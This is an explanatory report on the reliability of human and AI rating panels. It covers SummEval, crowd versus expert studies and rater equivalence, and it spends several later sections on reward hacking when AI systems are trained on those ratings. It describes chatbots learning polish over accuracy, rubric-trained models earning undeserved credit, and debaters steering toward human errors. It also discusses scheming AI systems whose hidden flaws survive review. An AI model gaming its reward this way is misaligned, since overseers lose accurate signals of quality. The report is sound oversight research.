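The expert and crowdworker panels that Narayanan compared are the clearest example of reliable panels that measure different things. Their ratings come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which both panels scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. One summary stated that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency, which is reasonable for a false statement in good English. The crowdworkers gave it 3.4 for both. Another summary stated that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues picked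 these examples to illustrate the problem, but the two groups also disagree in the full data.

Narayanan calculated how reliable each panel's average scores were, where 1 means no random error. The crowd's reliability was 0.82 to 0.83, depending on the criterion, and the experts' was 0.71 to 0.96. If both panels had measured the same quality, their averages should have correlated at about 0.77 to 0.90, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The actual correlations were all close to zero, so random error explains almost none of the panels' disagreement. Hiring more crowdworkers would only have measured the crowd's version of quality more precisely.

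A halo effect can't be the main explanation for the crowd's scores, although some evidence suggests one. Fabbri and colleagues noticed that the crowd gave similar scores on all four criteria, and Narayanan confirmed that the crowd's scores on different criteria correlated more strongly than the experts' did (0.54 on average, against 0.44). But if the crowdworkers had judged overall quality and given that score on every criterion, their overall scores should have matched the experts', and the two correlated at only 0.068. The crowd wasn't rewarding length either, since the correlations between its scores and summary length were all below 0.09.

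It is unclear what the crowd's scores measured. The system that wrote a summary explained about 1% of the variance in the crowd's scores, which is what chance would produce, and 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores. The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's scores, about twice what chance would produce. A mix-up that attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same article would create this pattern. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, but Narayanan's checks of the data could not have detected one. They reproduced published figures for agreement within each panel, which such a mix-up would not change.

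Narayanan also used an AI model as a third judge, and it agreed with the experts much more than with the crowd. As the model grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. This is further evidence in the experts' favour, but not proof, because the model and the experts could share the same conventions about good summaries.

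The experts' agreement also rose sharply once they had seen one another's scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers, who had only one round, scored 0.49, so they would have looked more reliable than the experts if the comparison had stopped after the first round.

Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers are bad at rating. These workers had passed a screening and earned $12 an hour on average, and the data can't separate the effect of who they were from the effect of how they worked.

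### Other comparisons of experts and crowds

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) hired professional translators to mark errors in the output of leading machine translation systems, with the whole document in view. The translators' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one crowdworkers had produced for an annual competition, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures matched the translators' judgments better than the crowdworkers did. The translators also used a more detailed method than the crowdworkers, so their skill may explain only part of the difference.

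Studies that supported using crowds for this work had tested older, weaker systems. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that their findings may not apply to better translations. The attention model would predict this, because a poor system's mistakes are easy to see, and as systems improve, a growing share of the remaining mistakes are hard to see.

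*LongEval* (2023) describes a comparison with known right answers, which the others lacked. The researchers planted errors in summaries and asked people to detect them. Workers on Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, even though they had passed Amazon's quality filters. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. If the workers' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 27 workers would be right about as often as one freelancer.

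But the workers' mistakes probably weren't independent. Their agreement score (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.15. If half the summaries contained errors and the workers were equally accurate on both halves, independent mistakes would have given about 0.06. The higher score implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 between workers' mistakes, which would make a panel of any size worth no more than ten independent raters. These numbers are rough because they come from a qualification test, but they suggest that no crowd of this kind would have matched one freelancer.

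### Where a crowd matches an expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, made the best-known case for using many non-expert raters. They asked ten Mechanical Turk workers to rate 100 newspaper headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. The researchers measured how closely a single expert's ratings, or the average ratings of several workers, correlated with the average ratings of five experts.

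| Rating | One expert | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | more than 10 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |

Across all seven ratings, four workers matched one expert on average. All 7,000 labels cost two dollars.

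The crowd also did well on tasks with a fixed answer. When ten workers voted on whether one sentence implied another, their vote was right 89.7% of the time, close to the 91% to 96% agreement among experts. Their vote on which of two events in a text happened first matched the expert label in 94% of cases.

These tasks meet the conditions for pooling unusually well. Each label concerns one quality, and a headline takes seconds to read and has nothing important hidden in it. For emotions, an ordinary reader's reaction is arguably what the labels are meant to capture, so the experts had little to add. A five-criterion judgement of medical advice has none of these advantages. The results therefore don't contradict those on summaries and translations, but they show that a professional title isn't enough to make someone a careful rater.

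### What a second rater reveals

The crowd workers in Snow and colleagues' study also caught an expert's mistake. In one task, they decided whether the word "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, the head of a foreign country or the President of the United States. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one of 177 passages, which was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The expert label was "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers rejected it.

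A project with only one rater would have kept the error. Asking the same person to rate some cases twice can expose slips but not habits. In the hospital example, the difference between two ratings of one case by the same hurried rater would have a variance of 0.8, twice the variance of private slips. With two different raters, the variance would be 1.0, because their personal misweightings differ too. Half of that 0.2 gap, or 0.1, is the variance due to one rater's personal misweighting.

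This is a good reason to have a second rater judge a sample of cases even when one rater does most of the work. However, comparing their ratings doesn't show which rater is wrong, and any error they share cancels out of the difference.

### Training and discussion

Stiennon and colleagues tried to make their labellers careful through training. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had rewarded summaries that the researchers considered poor, because the two groups judged quality differently. For the 2020 study, the researchers labelled many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New labellers completed paid practice in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers preferred and why. Before comparing two summaries, labellers had to write down what they thought each one meant without having read the original post. This made ambiguities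 easier to notice.

On the comparisons that the researchers had labelled most often, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data. The comparisons were between short summaries of Reddit posts, and the models that wrote the summaries are now very old. These figures aren't a guide to agreement on harder work.

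Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. It rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons with each other. Discussion can make raters more accurate if one person points out something the others missed, but it can also lead everyone to adopt the most persuasive person's mistake. Agreement rises in both cases, so the 95% is evidence of reliability, not validity. Once raters have talked, their labels are no longer independent, so a panel of them should count as little more than one opinion.

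Agreement wasn't a good way to select labellers either. Leaving out those who agreed less with others did not make the reward model more accurate.

### Rater equivalence

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose measuring a judge's quality by its rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel of ordinary raters that scores at least as well as the judge on the same cases. They developed the measure for AI classifiers, but it works equally well for a careful person. To find it, one scores panels of one, two, three or more raters, plots the scores against panel size, and sees where the curve reaches the judge's score. The result can be a fraction, so an equivalence of 1.96 means a panel with two raters on 96% of the cases and one on the rest.

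A careful label is worth buying if it costs less than the equivalent number of hurried ones. In the hospital example, a panel of k hurried raters has an average squared error of 0.45 + 0.50/k. A careful rater with an error of 0.55 is therefore equivalent to five hurried raters, and one with an error of 0.50 to ten. If the careful rater's error is 0.45 or lower, no panel of hurried raters can match it, and the equivalent number is infinite.

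Resnick and colleagues applied the measure to three existing datasets. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 raters after its probabilities were adjusted, though with a wide margin of error. A classifier of how credible news events seemed was worth only 0.48 raters. They also used Reddit votes to predict which of two images people would prefer. Most images had hundreds or thousands of votes, but knowing which of the two had more was worth only 2.39 people answering the question directly.

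The result depends on how the panel combines its labels. Resnick and colleagues used a method that learns from the other cases how much a given set of votes should change the prediction. When they used the raw share of votes instead, Reddit's score rose from 2.39 to 11.41 raters. Reddit's votes were no more informative than before, but small panels looked worse because their raw shares were overconfident. A fair comparison between a careful rater and a panel should therefore use the best available method to pool the panel's labels.

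The standard a judge is scored against matters even more. These three studies scored a judge by how well it predicted another ordinary rater's label. That works when the target is public opinion, but it would penalize a careful rater for avoiding a common mistake. In SummEval, an expert scored against the crowd would be worth much less than one crowdworker. For questions with a right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring judges against that answer wherever possible.

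Resnick and colleagues prove that when there are no known answers, scoring judges against the majority vote of a larger panel can make the evaluation worse. In their example, 20% of cases are easy ones where the answer is yes and 96% of raters get it right. In another 40%, the answer is no and 90% of raters get it right. In the remaining 40%, the answer is yes, but only 54% of raters get it right. The table shows how two classifiers would score against different standards.

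| Standard | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| One rater | 61.52% | 61.44% |
| Majority of three raters | 63.14% | 63.31% |

The first classifier is ten percentage points better. A single rater ranks the two correctly, but a majority vote of three reverses the order. The second classifier is better only on cases where the answer is no. Voting raises label accuracy from 90% to 97% on those cases, but only from 54% to 56% on the hardest ones. The second classifier's strength therefore counts for more under the three-rater standard, while most of the first classifier's advantage is on cases where the panel is still close to guessing.

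Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in their examples are small. A very large panel would give the right order here, because most raters are right about every type of case, but in practice a gap of less than 0.2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The larger problem is that a ten-point lead shrinks to almost nothing under both human standards, and nobody could tell this from the panel's labels alone.

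## Training an AI system on a panel's judgements

When a developer trains a chatbot on a panel's scores, the panel's mistakes affect what the chatbot writes, as well as the verdict on its answers, which is all they affect when a hospital uses a panel to compare two finished chatbots. An overrated answer earns the same reward as one that deserves the score, so the chatbot learns to produce both. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for exploiting errors in the scoring to get a higher score. Errors that raters make independently mostly cancel in the average, so a chatbot can gain little by exploiting them, but it can learn to trigger an error that all the raters share.

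### Picking the panel's favourite answer

The simplest way to optimise against a panel is to generate K answers to a question and keep the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyse this procedure for panels of AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, but the algebra also applies to people. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's quality, an offset shared by all answers to the question, and an error that varies between answers.

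If a panel scores every answer about alcohol one point too high, that offset doesn't change how those answers rank, but errors that vary between answers can. Suppose these errors have a part that all k raters share, with variance C, and an individual part with variance U. The panel's average then has an error variance of C + U/k. The expected variance of the raters' scores around their average for one answer is (k−1)U/k, so disagreement reflects only the part of the error that averaging reduces.

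A panel of nine of the hospital's hurried raters (C = 0.45, U = 0.50) has an error variance of 0.506 and a disagreement of 0.44. Another panel of nine, with C = 0.05 and U = 0.90, would have nearly twice the disagreement (0.80) but less than a third of the error variance (0.15). A developer who treated disagreement as a warning sign would therefore choose the less accurate panel.

The scores alone can't reveal C, because adding some amount to an answer's supposed quality and subtracting it from every rater's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Comparing the scores with an outside standard can reveal C, but errors in the standard distort the estimate. If the standard is a careful rater with an error variance of 0.10, that rater's mistakes look like errors shared by all nine panel members, and the panel's error variance appears to be 0.606. Afrin and Shihab show that using two careful raters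 with unrelated errors solves this problem. Multiplying the panel's discrepancy from one by its discrepancy from the other, and averaging over many answers, gives the correct value, 0.506. In their test on real AI judges, 80 pairs of answers gave an estimate too imprecise to be useful, and they calculate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how much the panel overrates the winning answer. Apart from the offset, the expected overrating is at most

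√(2v ln K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. The result requires that the errors average zero over the answers the system might generate, and that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. The proof uses the fact that, for any positive number λ, e raised to λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the same expression over all K errors. Each term in that sum averages at most e^(λ²v/2), so the largest error averages at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ to √(2 ln K / v) minimises this and gives the limit. The winner's expected shortfall in quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice as large.

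The table shows the limit on overrating in standard deviations of quality, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Answers generated, K | Nine hurried raters (v = 0.506) | Unlimited hurried raters (v = 0.45) | One careful rater (v = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.68 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.64 | 2.49 | 1.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.66 |

These are upper limits, and typical results are milder. If quality and error are normally distributed and unrelated, the nine raters overrate their favourite of 16 answers by 0.73 standard deviations, but that answer is still 1.44 standard deviations better than average.

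Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to five AI judges on 120 school mathematics problems. A small model that was rarely right made 32 attempts at each problem and solved about 37% of the problems at least once. Picking the attempt with the highest average score from all five judges gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average. The five-judge panel also overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

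The limit also holds for a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new answer still meet the same conditions given everything the search has seen. Afrin and Shihab note that these conditions can fail when the system keeps changing during training.

### When polish and accuracy come apart

Suppose accuracy and polish correlate at 0.6 in ordinary answers. The hospital cares only about accuracy, but its raters give each criterion a weight of 0.5. Their scores correlate at 0.89 with accuracy, and an answer that scores one point higher is, on average, one standard deviation more accurate. If the hospital generates 16 ordinary answers and keeps the one the raters score highest, that answer will be on average 1.58 standard deviations more accurate than usual. A perfect judge would achieve 1.77, so the raters look excellent by this measure.

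A developer then trains a chatbot on the panel's scores. The chatbot can easily learn to use headings, fluent sentences and a confident tone, but it needs knowledge to be accurate. If training raises polish by three standard deviations and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score rises by 1.5 points. Anyone relying on the relationship between score and accuracy before training would conclude that accuracy had improved by 1.5 standard deviations. If the extra polish lowers accuracy by half a standard deviation, the score still rises by 1.25 points.

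A thousand raters with the same weights would give the same scores. A reward model fitted to ordinary answers also has unstable weights, because the criteria are correlated.

Training on even a fairly careful rater's scores can favour polish over accuracy. If one step of training can raise polish by 0.10 or accuracy by 0.01, polish earns more reward unless the rater gives accuracy more than ten times as much weight. When a rater gives accuracy nine times as much weight, the scores correlate at 0.997 with accuracy in ordinary answers, but the chatbot would still learn polish first, and would learn accuracy only when further polish became harder to add.

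### Training on rubrics

Written criteria should make it harder to earn rewards with polish alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this, in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained to answer medical and science questions. During training, another AI model checked each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models from different developers then applied the same rubrics, as a check on whether the trained model deserved its scores.

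With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, all three stronger models rejected a growing share of the criteria that the checker had just begun to count as satisfied. Over the course of training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made nearly the same kinds of mistake. Both gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for claims that the answer only implied, and for content that was merely on topic. This suggests that a panel of checkers may not fix the problem, although checkers that make similar kinds of mistake don't necessarily make them on the same answers.

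A better checker also can't correct a bad rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained system's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained system's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training had these effects:

| Quality | Change |
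|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer must contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was on verified correctness or things to avoid. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Training raised the share of "must contain" criteria that the system satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

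This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The judges of overall quality were AI models too, and may have shared biases. The system trained with the better checker did keep improving on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, but this is only weak evidence of better answers because HealthBench also puts 76% of its weight on things an answer must contain.

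### Dropping and balancing criteria

Changing the criteria throughout training is one remedy for a system that learns tricks to satisfy particular ones. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. They used GPT-4o-mini as the checker and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly grade the system's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

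Without dropout, the two models' scores rose together at first, then diverged. For a system with 8 billion parameters, Claude's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

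Peak scores were only slightly higher with dropout, so dropout mainly slows the decline. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points more than the late average with dropout. But knowing when to stop requires a better judge than the one used for training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no outside judge. They have the system write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. In their four runs, this drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

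Dropout works less well when a rubric counts the same quality several times. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. Across two subjects and three model sizes, this raised Claude's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

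The largest of these gains is doubtful. It comes from the one setting with two runs of each method, and the researchers compared only the later pair, in which grouped dropout scored 25.9% and ordinary dropout 23.1%. In the earlier pair, grouped dropout scored 25.1% and ordinary dropout 26.2%. Averaging the runs reduces the gain to less than a point. The two runs of ordinary dropout differed by 3.1 points, more than any of the gains from grouping, so the main evidence for grouping is that grouped dropout scored higher in all six comparisons.

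Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, balanced the criteria instead. They sorted the criteria for chatbot answers into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each during training. The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. With the overlap between dimensions statistically removed, the scores for communication style and factual reliability both fell during training. The system was giving up qualities with little weight to improve those with more.

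To fix this, they compare answers to the same prompt on each dimension separately, standardise the scores so that every dimension has the same spread, and then average them. The table gives average benchmark scores late in training for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Ordinary rubric score | Better of two dropout settings | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
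| ResearchQA | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

Standardising the score on each dimension is essential. When Xia and colleagues weighted the dimensions equally without standardising, the chat score fell 2.65 points below the ordinary rubric's, because the dimensions with the widest spread dominated the total.

Balancing can't make up for a quality that the rubric leaves out. On the chat benchmark, training on a reward model's overall score gave 77.1, well above any method that used only the rubric. Adding the balanced rubric, and counting only the part of the overall score that the rubric didn't explain, raised the result to 79.6. An overall score can therefore reflect qualities that a list of criteria omits, at least in ordinary conversation, where the reward model had plenty of relevant training data.

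### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

People could check the answers themselves, with more time and access to other sources. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They told participants that an AI system's answers were usually but not always right. The system was right on 75% of the questions.

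In one study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after discussing them with the system. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every answer the system gave. Some participants first read the system's arguments for both options. These participants did better when the system's answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

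The other study gave 106 freelancers much more time. They saw the system's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, as long as the hospital's careful rater spends on an answer. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the AI system. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, participants were more confident in the system's answer, even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this in the second wave of the study.

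A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing the system's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for the people who saw the answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, but two others scored below 60%. One would expect the narrower spread among the 106 if most of them had followed the AI system and repeated its mistakes. A majority vote among them would then add little, because showing everyone the same answer gives them a shared source of error.

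The comparison with ten unaided people is exploratory. In the 2026 published version, Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Dividing the work by confidence

People and AI systems make different mistakes, so combining them can work if each handles the cases it judges better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by its Gemini models, each to be judged accurate or not. An AI rater searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

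Single human raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six raised this to 80.6%. Five independent raters of the same accuracy would have reached about 90%, so the raters evidently tended to make the same mistakes. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time.

However, on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but the combined verdicts also beat the AI rater alone at a range of other cut-offs.

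Jain and colleagues then gave the human raters different kinds of help from the AI rater. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were more accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from web pages did not over-rely on the AI rater in this way. They were right 79.3% of the time when the AI rater was right (71.3% unaided) and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong (61.5% unaided). Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when a majority vote of people with this help decided the low-confidence sentences.

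In a later round, single raters from the same pool had improved to 82.7% without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing which kind of help works as its raters gain experience.

In its research agenda on cognitive science, AISI asks whether pooling could give confident raters more weight. If raters err independently and their stated confidence is accurate, each rater's weight should be the logarithm of the odds that they are right. Two raters who are each 60% sure that an answer is safe have a combined weight of 0.81, so they are outvoted by one rater who is 90% sure that it isn't, whose weight is 2.20. This weighting would help a careful rater who had found a hidden mistake. But it would also have given more weight to Recchia and colleagues'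 participants as they became surer of wrong answers. Jain and colleagues could rely on their AI rater's confidence because they had checked it against known answers.

### A debate rule that allows for human error

In an AI debate, two systems argue about a claim and a person settles the points they dispute. If people are systematically wrong about some kinds of questions, the systems can learn to steer the argument toward those questions. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a rule for cases where people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones.

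One system, Alice, defends the claim, and another, Bob, opposes it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and change the human answers to them however he likes. To win, Alice needs an argument that still holds whichever answers Bob changes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when there is an argument that doesn't depend on any one such small set of answers. An argument with many separate lines of support may therefore succeed where one that rests on a single human judgement would usually fail.

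Irving points out that the rule depends on which questions count towards ε. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could ask strange questions that all fall within that 1%, much as the trained chatbot produced answers with a rare combination of polish and accuracy. Measuring ε on the questions debaters ask would avoid this mismatch, but one would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those questions.

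In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. A reply suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger expert teams with more time, where that produces better answers. It also suggested raising ε until the debates stop being useful and then lowering it slightly, which would set ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

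Dai also argued that the rule might give Bob too much power. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program will ever stop running, and an oracle that knows the answer for every program replaces the human judge. The programs relevant to this question are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overrule the oracle on every relevant one. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the answer without the oracle. Dai assumed that Bob chooses the set after learning the topic, and was unsure how closely the example resembles real debates. If real debates are similar, the rule would protect against human error partly by rejecting many true claims.

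### Putting the parts back together

Many proposals for scalable oversight break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check, as a rubric does with the quality of an answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that combining the parts can go wrong even when people judge each one correctly. They consider AI systems that do safety research on their successors. Training these systems to win human approval would remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.

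In their example, ten research papers each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers provide no evidence if it is. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high, even though nobody has misread any of the papers.

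Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. But others are hard to see, and papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but it would require trusting someone to choose them. Yin and colleagues could combine their specialists' verdicts with simple arithmetic, but judging whether a new system is safe doesn't reduce to ruling out options one at a time.

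Bowkis and colleagues think that breaking up a task still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research. They recommend testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't. The experts' answers would show whether a method had made the other judges more accurate.
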